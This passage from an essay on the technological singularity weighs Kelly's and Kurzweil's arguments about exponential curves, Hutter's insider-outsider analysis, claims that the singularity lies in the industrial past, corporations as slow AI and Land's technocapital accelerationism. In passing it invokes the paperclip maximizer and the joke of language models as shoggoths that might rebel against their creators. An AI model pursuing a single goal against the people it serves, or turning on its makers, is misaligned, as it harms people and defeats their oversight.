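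Kelly also raised two doubts separate from his arguments about curves and perception. The first was about immortality. Kurzweil and others expected that anyone who lived until the singularity could then live forever. Kelly compared this hope with the Rapture, when some Christians believe the faithful will go straight to heaven without dying. He answered that even superintelligent machines might not overcome bodily death quickly, and that a mind might not transfer well to a machine. His second doubt was about Good's intelligence explosion. A chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant but can't make a mind cleverer than its own. Kelly distinguished minds that can imagine another intelligence but can't build one (Type 1), minds that can build an equal but nothing much better (Type 2), and minds that can build one clever enough to build a still better one (Type 3). Nobody has shown that humans are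 Type 3, although people assume they are.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that chimpanzees fall short because they lack the means to create technology, including a thumb that can handle objects precisely. People, he said, were already modelling parts of their own brains. He expected them to work out how the brain's several hundred regions operate within about twenty years, and so to have the software methods behind human intelligence. Twenty years later, neuroscientists have no such account of the whole brain, and AI has advanced mainly by training neural networks on large amounts of data. Kurzweil had allowed for other sources of intelligent software, so the missed forecast doesn't settle Kelly's question. But if people are Type 3, somebody could build the first machine that improves on itself, and that would happen on a particular date. Kelly's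 doubt therefore doesn't support the idea that all dates are alike.

### The same curve from every date

The argument about curves needs only a line of algebra. Suppose that a quantity, such as the power of computers, grows as e^(kt), where t is the date and k sets the speed of growth. Someone who draws the curve at date T normally makes the chart just tall enough for the latest value, e^(kT). The height of the curve at any earlier date, as a fraction of the chart's height, is then:

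e^(kt) / e^(kT) = e^(−k(T − t))

T appears on the right-hand side only in T − t, the number of years before the chart ends. Two people who draw the curve decades apart therefore get the same picture if their charts cover the same number of years.

If a quantity doubles every two years, its curve passes a tenth of its final height about 6.6 years before the chart ends. That point falls in 1973 on a chart ending in 1980, and in 2019 on one ending in 2026. The line stays close to the bottom of the chart until then and rises steeply afterwards. Each chart-maker would conclude that progress had taken off a few years earlier, although the quantity would be more than eight million times as large in 2026 as in 1980.

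The curve's steepness is misleading in the same way. On a square chart covering thirty years, a curve that doubles every two years meets the right-hand edge at nearly 85 degrees, which looks vertical. Kelly's update describes drawings by Philip Winston, who extended an exponential curve ten years at a time. With a two-year doubling time, ten more years multiply the quantity by 32, so the old peak shrinks to 3 per cent of the new height and the part that looked vertical now looks flat.

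Kelly overstated his case when he wrote that the slope at the end of an exponential chart is infinite. The slope is only a constant multiple of the current value. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, made a similar point against a literal singularity in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In a follow-up post, he gave the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent a year. The balance grows exponentially, doubling about every 70 years, but its owner never experiences a "wealth explosion".

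In a comment on the first post, Kevin Kenny suggested that exponential growth may feel uneventful, even though each step is larger than the last, because people mostly perceive proportions. A clerk might take a minute over a ledger entry, an adding machine a couple of seconds and a punched-card tabulator a hundredth of a second, and those differences are huge. But another hundred operations a second make no noticeable difference to a machine that already does billions. If Kenny is right, people living through steady exponential growth will feel roughly as much progress each year as their grandparents did.

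Kelly's argument holds only while the doubling time stays constant. He applied it to the whole of history, writing that exponential growth goes back to the beginning of the cosmos and that the singularity has therefore been about to happen for millions of years. But the doubling time of the human population has changed. Paul Christiano, also commenting on Princeton CITP, pointed out that population once grew by 0.001 per cent a year, then by 0.01, then by 0.1 and then by 1 per cent. Those rates correspond to doubling times of roughly 69,000, 6,900, 690 and 69 years, so anyone able to measure the doubling time could have told one era from another. Growth has slowed since the 1960s, but that also changes the doubling time, so it doesn't support Kelly's view that every date in history looks alike.

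### A chart that always ends now

Kelly took his main illustration from "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book that covers major events from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances along them represent equal multiples. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, which suggests that major events have come faster and faster.

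Kevin Drum, a blogger who largely accepted Kurzweil's forecast, noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart, which they plainly weren't. He asked why the singularity was still forty years away when the chart seemed to show that it was imminent.

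The line leads to "now" because Kurzweil counted the years backwards from now. Drum wrote that major inventions were several thousand years apart ten thousand years ago and a few decades apart a century ago. For inventions a month old, his extended line gives a gap of a week. In each case the gap is roughly a quarter to a half of the time before the present. If it were always a quarter, the gap would be six hours for an invention made a day ago and fifteen seconds for one made a minute ago. Because a logarithmic axis has no zero, Drum could have extended the line forever without reaching the present, and the gap would have kept shrinking.

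The line also depends heavily on which events go into the chart. If every gap is a quarter of the time before the present, the list contains about eight events between 10 and 100 years ago, about eight between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on for each factor of ten. Any list with that spacing produces the same line, whatever the events are.

People may make lists of this kind because of how they remember the past. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber described a similar pattern over the last 40,000 years, in which the intervals between the most notable events seemed to be converging to zero within the next few decades. He asked whether this was just a by-product of the way people allocate memory to past events. He returned to the question in *2006* (2007), counting back in 80-year lifetimes from around 2040, when the pattern ends. Writing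 and the first civilisations come 64 lifetimes before that, or a little over 5,000 years. Schmidhuber allowed each date an error of about 10 per cent, which for writing is five centuries in either direction and leaves a good deal of room to choose events that fit.

He suggests that people and history books give the same amount of space to longer and longer stretches of the past. A history of inventions might have one chapter on the last ten years, one on the twenty years before that and one on the forty before those. If each chapter has one great invention, the inventions will cluster towards the publication date, whenever the book appears.

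Kelly also made a more general claim, that any log-log graph (one with two logarithmic axes) will show a singularity at time zero, which is now. But if major events had come exactly once a century, the points on Kurzweil's chart would form a horizontal line. An exponential quantity doesn't produce a break at zero either. Its size A years ago was e^(−kA) times today's, so the curve levels off at today's value as A approaches zero. Kelly also described exponential growth as a straight line on a log-log graph, but it is straight only when the time axis is linear. Kurzweil's straight line represents hyperbolic growth, in which the gap between events is proportional to the time left before a final date, here the present, and events become infinitely frequent at that date.

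Kelly claimed that earlier observers would have drawn the same chart. He imagined Benjamin Franklin doing so in 1800, ten years after Franklin's death, and the version of the essay in Veneer Magazine moves the scene to the 1700s. If inventions really were accelerating towards 2005, and each gap was a quarter of the time left until then, Franklin in 1790 would have found the ancient inventions on a straight line. But the gap after an invention made in 1690 would have been 79 years, rather than the 25 predicted from his line. The points would have levelled off as they approached his own day, and he would have seen no singularity there.

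Franklin's chart would have stayed straight only if people in every age choose more events from times close to their own, as Schmidhuber suspected. The singularity would then look near from every date, as Kelly says, but the chart would be no evidence that history had accelerated. Kelly doesn't offer a list of great inventions drawn up in the eighteenth century, which would help to show whether the straight line comes from how people choose events or from real acceleration.

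Kurzweil rejected Drum's extension twice. In a reply that Drum added to his Washington Monthly post, he explained that a log-log plot shows only that something has accelerated in the past, and that its time axis can't run into the future. He told Kelly in 2006 that the extension was "utterly invalid", for the same reasons Kelly had given. He wrote that a forecaster extending such a trend should put the dates on a linear axis and use the logarithmic axis for the time each new technology takes to come into mass use. If that time halved every decade, from sixteen years to eight and then to four, it would keep shrinking but never reach zero. The forecaster would also have to check that nothing was about to stop the trend. So Kurzweil and Kelly agreed that the chart can't date the singularity, although its title, "Countdown", suggests that it can.

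### Growth measured against a fixed level

Kurzweil's more important reply was that smooth growth can still become explosive when it reaches a level that transforms the world. He accepted that an exponential curve is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and he called discussions of infinity irrelevant. By "singularity" he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but an outside observer can't easily see further.

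His example was the Arpanet, the research network that developed into the internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, and then to 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it went from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million. The curve looked the same, but the consequences were far greater.

Kelly's algebra shows why this reply succeeds. The date T dropped out of the formula because the chart-maker divided by the latest value. If the chart-maker instead divides by a fixed quantity L, the height of the curve is e^(kt)/L, which depends on the date. Since e^(kt) reaches L when t = (ln L)/k, people in 1980 and 2026 who agree on k and L will calculate the same year.

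World population is a reasonable choice of L for a communications network, since it changes slowly compared with the network's size. On Kurzweil's figures, the network went from one node for every 500,000 or so people to one for every 70 or 80 in thirteen years. At the later density, a network can carry a country's shopping and private letters, which it can't do at the earlier one. A fixed level can also end growth. If each person wanted only one connection, the doubling could have continued for only about six more years.

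A reader of the 2026 repost raised a related objection in the comments, based on phase transitions. Water may cool at the same rate for hours, with nothing in that rate to mark the freezing point, but at zero degrees its molecules lock into a new arrangement. The reader thought the question about the singularity had always been whether new ways of coordinating would reorganise everything below them. In a reply that appears to be his own, Kelly agreed, admitted conflating the phase transition with the intelligence explosion, and added that a phase transition could come "any day now". If so, there is a special date after all, and Kelly can only call it meaningless to try to read that date off an exponential curve.

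For superintelligence, the fixed level is human ability. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil cited four ways of estimating the computing power needed to reproduce the working of a human brain, with results from 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, this hundredfold uncertainty shifts the date by ten years. Uncertainty about the software is harder to convert into years, because there is no growth curve for the ideas still needed.

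Kelly is right about the shape of the curve, and Kurzweil is right that the shape doesn't settle the matter. But Kurzweil agreed with Kelly that the singularity "is not a discrete event", so its date depends on the level he chose. By his own account, the internet passed a transforming level in the 1990s, and he didn't call that the singularity. If growth passes many such levels, he needs a reason to reserve the word for one of them. Good's argument gives a reason to choose human-level ability in machine design, but not the billionfold increase on which Kurzweil based his date of 2045.

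Kelly never denied that machines could become capable enough to matter. *A New Kind of Mind* (Kelly, 2009) predicted that cheap, powerful and ubiquitous AI would disrupt people's lives hundreds of times more than electrification had.

### Whether people inside a transition could notice it

Kelly had argued in 2006 that people would miss a change on that scale, and he considered this his most important point. He held that a transition to a new level of organisation is visible only from the new level, after arrival. To a single neuron, the growth of a mind would seem a slow and continuous gathering of neurons. Kelly expected people to find life ordinary over the next hundred years while something new built up, until they slowly realised that they had had new tools for some time. His view has changed little. In a post of October 2026, carried by RSS Parrot's *The Technium*, he describes a possible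 world fifty years ahead in which most AI is invisible.

To illustrate the point, Kelly retold a friend's story about cavemen eating around a fire 100,000 years ago. One of them excitedly announces that they are talking and using words. Another asks whether he has finished with his bone and accuses him of drinking again. In the 2026 version, Kelly added that the scene could never have happened, because nobody can see a singularity until it is over.

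The story works as a joke because one of the cavemen does notice. He can because he already has the word "talking", and people who have language can see without hindsight that animals and babies lack it. The first speakers were in a different position, partly because language probably developed over a great many generations, so no one lived long enough to compare life before and after it. People can make that comparison when a change is faster. For example, French writers were already using the phrase "industrial revolution" by the 1830s, when the steam railway was still a novelty.

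The comparison with a neuron is also weaker than it looks, because people, unlike neurons, can measure things that no individual sees. For example, statisticians noticed when the growth rate of world population peaked and began to fall, even though nobody experiences that rate.

Kelly's argument also weakens his own 2026 note. If people inside a transition can't perceive it, life feeling ordinary is no evidence that nothing is happening. Kelly lives in the same period as the people he corrects, so he is no better able than they are to tell whether their singularity is an illusion. He can still use the argument about curves, but it shows only that their evidence is bad.

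In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) gave a more exact version of the claim. He imagined a society of software minds, perhaps copies of human ones, living in a virtual world. He called them insiders, and the biological people watching them outsiders. What the insiders notice depends on how they use extra computing power.

| Use of the extra computing power | Effect on the insiders |
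|---|---|
| Speeding up the minds and their surroundings equally | They notice nothing, unless they can see the outside world, which appears to slow down |
| Adding more minds of the same kind | Society may develop faster, but no individual becomes more intelligent without limit |
| Speeding up only the minds | They have longer to think about each observation, but less information for the time they spend |
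| Speeding up only the surroundings | They have more information for each decision, but less time to think about it |

The uniform speed-up is the case closest to Kelly's. Hutter quotes Yudkowsky's example, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last and the series ends after four years, as measured by outsiders. The insiders think twice as fast after every doubling, so for them each doubling takes two years, just as the first one did. They experience ordinary exponential growth that never ends, and only outsiders can assign the singularity a date.

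Hutter noted that this reverses what happens at a black hole. A falling astronaut reaches the centre in a finite time by his own watch, while a distant observer sees him slow down and never quite disappear. In the virtual world, the insiders have an endless future by their own clocks, but it all fits into a finite period outside. An explanation of the singularity that uses the event horizon therefore needs to specify which side of it people are on.

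The outsiders don't get a clear view either. If the insiders convert a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, outsiders can at first record events and replay them in slow motion, with a growing delay, but later their recording equipment will fail to keep up. Even a perfect recording might not help, because fully compressed information looks exactly like random noise. If the insiders instead keep converting more matter into computers, outsiders will have to compete with them for resources and probably flee. Outsiders don't witness intelligence becoming infinite in either case. Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion has really happened if nobody on either side experiences one.

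His analysis supports Kelly much less than it first appears to. Insiders fail to notice a uniform speed-up because their thoughts and clocks speed up together, but biological people's brains would run at the same speed as before, and the seasons would pass at the same rate. In an economy that doubles every 13 weeks, as in one of Hanson's projections, a pregnancy would last for about three doublings. People would resemble the minds in the last row of the table, whose surroundings have sped up and who have more information than they can think through. Kelly gives a different reason, which is that people lack the concepts to recognise a new level. That may be true of some changes, but his main examples are language and writing, both of which developed slowly.

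Another objection came from a blogger for The New Atlantis, who argued that a singularity people could live through without noticing, or whose occurrence they could dispute, can't be the one believers hope for. He compared it to an eschaton, the end of the world in Christian theology, and wrote that an unrecognised eschaton "is no eschaton at all". This is a fair objection to Kurzweil, who promises immortality, which people would surely notice. It has less force against Hanson, whose singularity requires only a lasting jump in the growth rate.

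### What outside measurements can detect

How far Kelly's two arguments undermine the idea of a singularity depends on what people mean by the word. If they mean the speed of change, neither argument applies, because economists can measure the doubling time of output in years, and technology doesn't alter the length of a year. A constant doubling time would support Kelly's view that no date is special, but a fall from 20 years to a few months would refute it, even if life still felt ordinary to people at the time.

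Vinge's definition is harder to test because rapid progress alone doesn't meet it. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge wrote, such progress would bring only a glut of technical riches. The date on which a machine overtakes the best people in a field doesn't depend on when someone draws the chart. Hutter's outsiders could track machine intelligence up to a point by testing machines against people. Beyond that point they could no longer judge most of the machines' work, but they could still see, without following a machine's reasoning, that it had won a game of chess or that its medicine had cured a disease. Such results would show that the machine was better than people, but not how much better.

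Kelly's case is strongest when the singularity means the point beyond which nobody can predict. Suppose planners can imagine the effects of a thirtyfold increase in computing power but no more. If computing power doubles every two years, they can see about ten years ahead, whether they are planning in 1980 or 2026. The opaque wall that Vinge described therefore stays ten years away, like Kelly's "traveling mirage." But if the doubling time fell to six months, they could see only about two and a half years ahead, and researchers could detect the change by checking whether forecasts had begun to fail sooner than they used to.

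The transition need not be in the future by any of these measurements. In his 2026 note, Kelly leaves open the possibility that it has already happened. Other writers have argued that it has, usually pointing to the industrial revolution.

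## The claim that the singularity is already behind us

In the 2010 blog post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that the singularity had already happened. He identified it with the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and thought it was over by the close of 1918. A fantasy novel had reminded him of the idea, which he called a "semi-crank pet notion". The "past light-cone" of the title is a physics term for all the events that could have affected an observer by now.

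His argument is a list of six things people expect of a singularity, each followed by the word "Check". The post is a few paragraphs long and leaves readers to supply the historical evidence. The items also support different versions of the idea, which Bostrom had separated into extreme speed, superintelligence and unpredictability.

### The checklist and the historical record

Shalizi starts with exponential growth in technology that even geniuses can't extrapolate far ahead. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons tried to extrapolate Britain's coal production. British mines were producing about 84 million tons a year, and he calculated that growth of 3.5 per cent a year would raise this to 2,607 million tons by 1961. He considered this impossible, and because he saw no good substitute for coal, he expected Britain's growth to stall. In 1961 the mines produced less than 200 million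 tons, and the country was far richer, partly because it also burned oil. Failures like this fit the meaning of "singularity" as unpredictability. But the growth was extremely fast only compared with what came before. On most modern estimates, British output grew by less than 2 per cent a year between 1780 and 1830, so it took more than 35 years to double, compared with 900 years for Hanson's farming economy.

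The upheaval in human life, which Shalizi extends to ecology, mentality and social organisation, is easier to document. The 1851 census found just over half the people of England and Wales living in towns, up from about a third in 1801. By 1911 only about one British worker in twelve was in farming. In 1913 the chemical company BASF opened the first plant to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and by common estimates nearly half the world's population now depends on food grown with fertiliser made this way. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, the economic historian DeLong (2013) endorsed the post on these grounds. He argued that before 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, so historians could treat it as background, but that from about 1750 economic change became fast enough to drive the rest of history. His argument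 fits the speed meaning, applied to society as well as to machines.

Shalizi's claim that the old limits of space and time disappeared is a forgivable exaggeration. News of Abraham Lincoln's assassination took twelve days to reach London in April 1865. The following year, engineers completed a lasting telegraph cable across the Atlantic, and messages began to cross in minutes, more than a thousand times faster. No later technology could save another twelve days, because messages already took only minutes. Faster messages are not the same as faster technological change, so this item supports the speed meaning only indirectly.

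Karl Marx's notes on machinery from the late 1850s are close to what Shalizi meant by the fusion of people and machines. As Mackay and Avanessian's anthology *#ACCELERATE#* summarises them, workers had once used tools to extend their own powers, but in the factory the machine set the worker in motion and made him one of its organs. In 1913 and 1914 Henry Ford's engineers introduced a moving assembly line that set the pace of work and cut the time to assemble a car's chassis from about twelve and a half hours to 93 minutes. This kind of fusion fits none of Bostrom's meanings. It resembles Vinge's idea of people closely linked to computers, but Vinge expected the link to make people more intelligent, whereas Adam Smith worried in 1776 that a lifetime spent on a few simple operations would make workers less intelligent.

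Shalizi's most original item is the creation of vast, inhuman systems for processing information, by which he meant markets and modern bureaucracies. If any item on his list fits the superintelligence meaning, this one does. He and the political scientist Henry Farrell later gave an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few grades so that distant buyers could order it without inspecting it. The grades left out most of what a farmer knew about his crop. Grain elevator owners exploited this by mixing good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, and farmers found it hard to organise against a system that looked purely technical.

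The last item is what Shalizi called the "implacable" drive of these systems to draw in more of the world. He chose "drive" because he thought "agenda" and "purpose" too human. British warships forced China to open ports to trade in 1842, and American warships did the same to Japan in 1854. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, exports rose from about 1 per cent of world output in 1820 to 8 per cent in 1913. They fell to between 5 and 6 per cent by 1950, after two world wars and a depression, so the drive was less implacable than Shalizi claimed. Expansion fits Bostrom's speed meaning of the singularity only if larger markets also make technology improve faster.

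### Why 1918 is a poor end date

Shalizi doesn't explain why the singularity should have ended with the First World War. Maddison estimates that world output per person grew by about 1.3 per cent a year between 1870 and 1913 and by nearly 3 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, so the fastest growth came decades after 1918.

Writers who agree with Shalizi also disagree about when, or whether, the singularity ended. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson argued separately that it had already happened, citing his mother's life as evidence. As a girl in Kentucky, she lived thirty miles from the nearest city, an overnight trip by steamboat. She later flew to New York in three hours, and two weeks before her death she took a telephone call from Thailand. In Bisson's view, everything since has been refinement, with the iPod, for example, improving on the wind-up gramophone. But much of what he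 describes, including broadcast radio, television and routine air travel, came after 1918. DeLong divided the transformation into two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010, and thought it was still incomplete. In 2013 he estimated that at least a quarter of the world's people lived lives hard to distinguish from those of their pre-industrial ancestors.

The economist J. W. Mason, in *The Singularity Is Over*, came closer to defending the date. He wrote that technological innovation had been slower over the previous fifty years than in any other fifty-year period since the end of the eighteenth century. A commenter replied that much of the world, including China, was still industrialising quickly. Both can be right, since Mason was describing new inventions and the commenter the spread of old ones. A singularity defined by invention could therefore end generations before one defined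 by how most people live.

Shalizi has since dropped the end date. In their 2026 paper, he and Farrell write that the singularity "began two centuries ago" and that AI belongs to another stage of what they call the Long Industrial Revolution. Although this account treats the singularity as ongoing, it has the same sceptical purpose as the earlier post, which is to persuade readers that people have already lived through the kind of changes those readers expect AI to bring.

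### A singularity without a superhuman machine

The strongest objection is that nothing on Shalizi's list is a machine that designs better machines or exceeds human intellect. Industrial machines helped people make better ones, but people still did the designing. In the 1770s the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a mill that could bore cylinders accurately enough for James Watt's steam engine, and one of Watt's first engines then pumped air into Wilkinson's furnaces, but the engine didn't make either man a better engineer. In Good's argument the designer itself improves with each round, which is why he expected an explosion.

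In *The Singularity is Here*, the essayist David Perell starts from a dictionary definition in which AI and other technologies become so advanced that humanity undergoes "a dramatic and irreversible change". He openly removes AI from the definition and concludes that the singularity began in the industrial revolution. His conclusion follows only because he changed the definition. The new definition is also too broad, since farming and writing changed human life dramatically and irreversibly too.

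A better reply is that markets and bureaucracies already process information beyond any person's grasp. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) explains this with an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. A company that makes car batteries needs lithium, but its managers don't need to know how miners extract it. They need only the price, which reflects the decisions of many people who do know something about mining, shipping or other uses of the metal. Bureaucracies simplify the world with categories. The anthropologist James Scott argued that officials replaced detailed local knowledge with standard records so that a state could see, tax and organise its citizens.

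This shows that such systems exceed people in scale and coordination, but not that they are intelligent. The weather is also too complex for anyone to grasp in full, but it isn't more intelligent than anyone. Markets do solve problems that no person could, such as supplying a large city with food every day, but superintelligence requires a far wider range of abilities. A market can't prove a theorem or design a bridge unless somebody in it does the work. Shalizi and Farrell's argument doesn't depend on whether a group's combined abilities should count as an intelligence of its own. Shalizi wrote that these systems "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", and Farrell says the same of both markets and AI models. They are therefore proposing a singularity without superintelligence, which Vinge's definition rules out.

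Markets and bureaucracies are also much older than the nineteenth century. Farrell and Shalizi call bureaucracy ancient, and Chinese emperors had been choosing officials by written examination for more than a thousand years before the first steam railway. The number of people these systems could coordinate increased greatly in the long nineteenth century, but Shalizi needs a reason to place the break there rather than at an earlier increase.

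Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, denies that any past transition was a strict singularity, because people eventually brought each disruption under control through new norms and institutions. The history of factory work partly supports him, since British children worked long hours in cotton mills for decades before an effective law limited their hours in 1833. But Makrehchi treats institutions as the remedy, whereas Shalizi counts bureaucracy among the inhuman systems that the upheaval produced. People also can't apply Makrehchi's test during a transition, because they don't yet know whether they will control it.

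### Corporations as slow AI

The novelist Charles Stross (2018) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" in *Dude, you broke the future!*, a keynote speech to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. He dated the arrival of artificial intelligence to between 1553 and 1844. English merchants founded one of the first joint-stock companies in 1553, and in 1844 Parliament let people create a company by registering it for a fee. The law treats a company as a person that can own property and make contracts. The company carries on while its employees come and go, as cells do in a body.

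Stross used the comparison to explain how an artificial system can pursue a goal that nobody in it would choose. AI researchers illustrate this danger with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that has the single aim of making paperclips and turns everything within reach into them. A corporation that makes no money goes bankrupt or is bought by a competitor, so making money becomes a goal for every corporation, whatever its official purpose. Stross's example is the car industry, together with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it. None of these industries existed to kill people, but road accidents killed about 1.25 million people a year. Cory Doctorow, writing for Boing Boing (2017), said that he and the writer Ted Chiang held much the same view of corporations, and that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fears about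 the businesses they supposedly command.

A reader on the discussion site MetaFilter, in *Dude you broke the future* (2018), objected that a corporation has to respond to customers, competitors and the rest of society, whereas a paperclip maximizer ignores everything except its own aim. Stross's evidence partly supports the objection. He notes that regulators forced carmakers to add seat belts and crumple zones, although he also describes industries capturing their regulators and technologies developing faster than the law. He also says that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20. If corporations could steadily redesign themselves to become more capable, some should have gained a growing lead over the rest and lasted longer.

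The word "slow" is an important qualification. A corporation runs at the speed of its employees, who work during the day and take years to train, so it has no obvious way to start an intelligence explosion. Stross gave dates for the first artificial intelligence, but he wasn't claiming that an intelligence explosion or a singularity had occurred. He rejected the singularity as an explanation of events, called its followers' beliefs a warmed-over Christian heresy, and wanted to study corporations for what they reveal about the AI people are building now.

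### Language models as a new social technology

Farrell and Shalizi (2023) brought AI into the argument with *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay published in *The Economist* in June. It began with an internet joke about the shoggoth, a shapeless monster that H. P. Lovecraft invented for a horror novel. People who worried about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, liked to draw them as shoggoths wearing friendly masks. Lovecraft's shoggoths rebelled against their creators, and the joke implied that AI might too. Farrell and Shalizi accepted that language models were monsters of a kind, but thought they were much like two older monsters, the market and the bureaucracy. They argued that all three reduce a vast body of human knowledge to something people can use. A market price summarizes many decisions about production, and a language model condenses a huge amount of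 text.

In his longer version, Farrell concluded that anyone who properly understood this would stop worrying about the singularity, because it had already happened. That doesn't follow. Hanson also counts the industrial revolution as a singularity, and for him it is a reason to expect another. The comparison also has a weak point. In his own note on the essay, *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi observes that markets, corporations and states don't merely use the products of human intelligence but "actually run on human beings". Language models run on computers, so their owners can copy them in minutes and speed them up with better hardware, which nobody can do with a civil service. That difference matters more to Good's argument than the resemblance does.

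In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in the journal *Science* in March 2025, Farrell, Shalizi, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans set out the theory more fully. They argued that people should see large models as a new way to use information that others have accumulated, rather than as intelligent agents in the making. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is, on this view, dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters shaped the model. Cultural and social technologies produce summaries that are useful but leave things out. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key numbers and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instabilities behind the crisis were building up.

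This comparison raises good questions about who gains and loses when AI changes how people share information. As an argument against a future singularity, it depends heavily on what the models can't do. Farrell and colleagues said that existing systems were very far from the human ability to explore the world, revise beliefs and set new goals, and that more data and computing power would not change this for large models. But they saw no reason in principle why some artificial system couldn't acquire these abilities, since human brains have them. Developers now also train models by rewarding success on difficult tasks, as well as by having them predict text, so "summary" describes less of what the models have learned than it used to. *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) quotes an August 2025 post in which Farrell wrote that the theory "pushes Singularity thinking to one side". That description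 is fair, because the theory addresses different questions and doesn't show that a singularity is impossible.

### Land's technocapital singularity

The British philosopher Nick Land told a similar history, but as an enthusiast, in "Meltdown", a 1994 talk at the University of Warwick. In its first sentence, which Quotewise reproduces, Land describes the Earth as "captured by a technocapital singularity" that begins with Renaissance rationality and ocean navigation. He means that merchants around 1500 had new methods of calculation and new sea routes, and trade began to pay for technology that made more trade possible. In his account, the process then sped up and broke down older social orders, until markets started to produce intelligence itself. Unlike Shalizi's singularity, which ended in 1918, Land's has been in progress for five centuries.

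Land stated the causal claim more plainly in 2017. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* starts from the difference between two kinds of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room's temperature steady, switching the heating off when the room gets too warm. In positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change. Land argues that commerce and industry reinforce each other in this way. Profits pay for better machines, which make more goods to sell, which bring in more profits. He calls humanity the "temporary host" of the process and denies that people control it.

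In *Teleoplexy* (Urbanomic, 2014), Land connects acceleration to the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's theory of roundabout production, meaning production by indirect methods. For example, a man who fishes by hand might spend a week making a net. He eats less that week but catches far more afterwards, and he can use some of the surplus to build a boat. For Land, saving and technical improvement are therefore parts of one process, and capital accumulates by continually diverting resources from consumption into better equipment.

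So far this is a strong version of a familiar idea, since many economists accept that investment and technology reinforce each other. Land's wording becomes much stranger when he reverses the direction of time. In his essay "Machinic Desire", which Triple Ampersand (2025) quotes, he writes that what people see as the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself out of the resources of its enemy, humanity. In 1994, Sadie Plant and Land called this "anastrophe", which they defined as the future coming together.

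Taken literally, the claim is that an effect comes before its cause, and Land offers no evidence for that. Anyone who tells a history with its ending in mind can easily make that ending look inevitable, whatever it is, as if the future were assembling itself. If the ending is a superintelligent machine, then double-entry bookkeeping, the steam engine and the microchip all look like planned steps towards it, and the many inventions that led nowhere drop out of the story.

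The image does capture one real effect, which needs no backward causation. Investors who expect powerful AI fund the research that might produce it, so beliefs about the future change what happens now, even if those beliefs are false. Railway investors in the 1840s, for example, paid for lines because they expected profits that often never came.

### What could count against Land's account

"Meltdown" makes one testable claim. It lists thresholds in 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each interval is half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's example of computers that redesign themselves, so the series converges on 2012. Urbanomic's *Editors' Introduction* (2012) to Land's collected writings also describes a circuit that reaches "infinite density" in a stated year. Nothing of the kind happened in 2012. If a defender calls the series poetry, it can't also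 serve as evidence that the process is accelerating.

If the feedback between commerce and industry were a runaway process, the growth rate of the world economy should keep rising, but it has fallen since the 1960s. Positive feedback can level off if the gains from investment shrink, as they might in Good's sequence of machines.

Land has two ways to avoid this evidence. He defines capital as whatever drives social and historical acceleration. A planned economy that accelerated would therefore count as capital, and whatever held back a stagnating capitalist economy would not. The claim that capital accelerates history is true by definition, so no observation can refute it. A critic writing for the Diffractions Collective noticed a related problem in "Teleoplexy", where Land says history has an inexorable direction but allows only the process itself to measure it.

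Land's other defence is that politics could be to blame for any slowdown. Lyddon, in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, quotes an early book in which Land writes that capitalism has never existed as an "achieved system", because governments have always restrained competition. If that restraint slows growth, growth should be faster where governments interfere less, but the record of the last century doesn't support that well. World output per person grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, when most rich countries had high taxes and strict controls on the movement of money, and it grew more slowly after governments relaxed those controls. South Korea industrialised rapidly while officials directed credit to the industries they favoured. Recovery from the war and the chance to copy foreign technology explain some of that growth, so the comparison isn't decisive.

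Evidence could refute Land's theory only if he defined capital without mentioning acceleration, for example as private investment in machinery, and specified how much growth should speed up as that investment rises, and over how many years. He does neither. In his account, people do little except host the process until machines can continue without them. Other writers give people a larger role, and argue that people and their machines already form a single system that is improving itself.

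## The claim that people and machines already form a self-improving system

Tim Tyler, a programmer who posts essays and videos about machine intelligence on his own website, made this argument most plainly in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. The essay is undated, but Tyler probably wrote it around 2009, when he released a video on the same theme. It can't be much later than 2011, because a talk that cites it refers to the fifteen years since Google's start in 1996.

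Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that far surpasses any person, and nobody had built one. Tyler thought this definition was too narrow. In his view, the process needs only an intelligent system that can change how it works, and civilisation and its tools already form such a system.

### Machines that help to design machines

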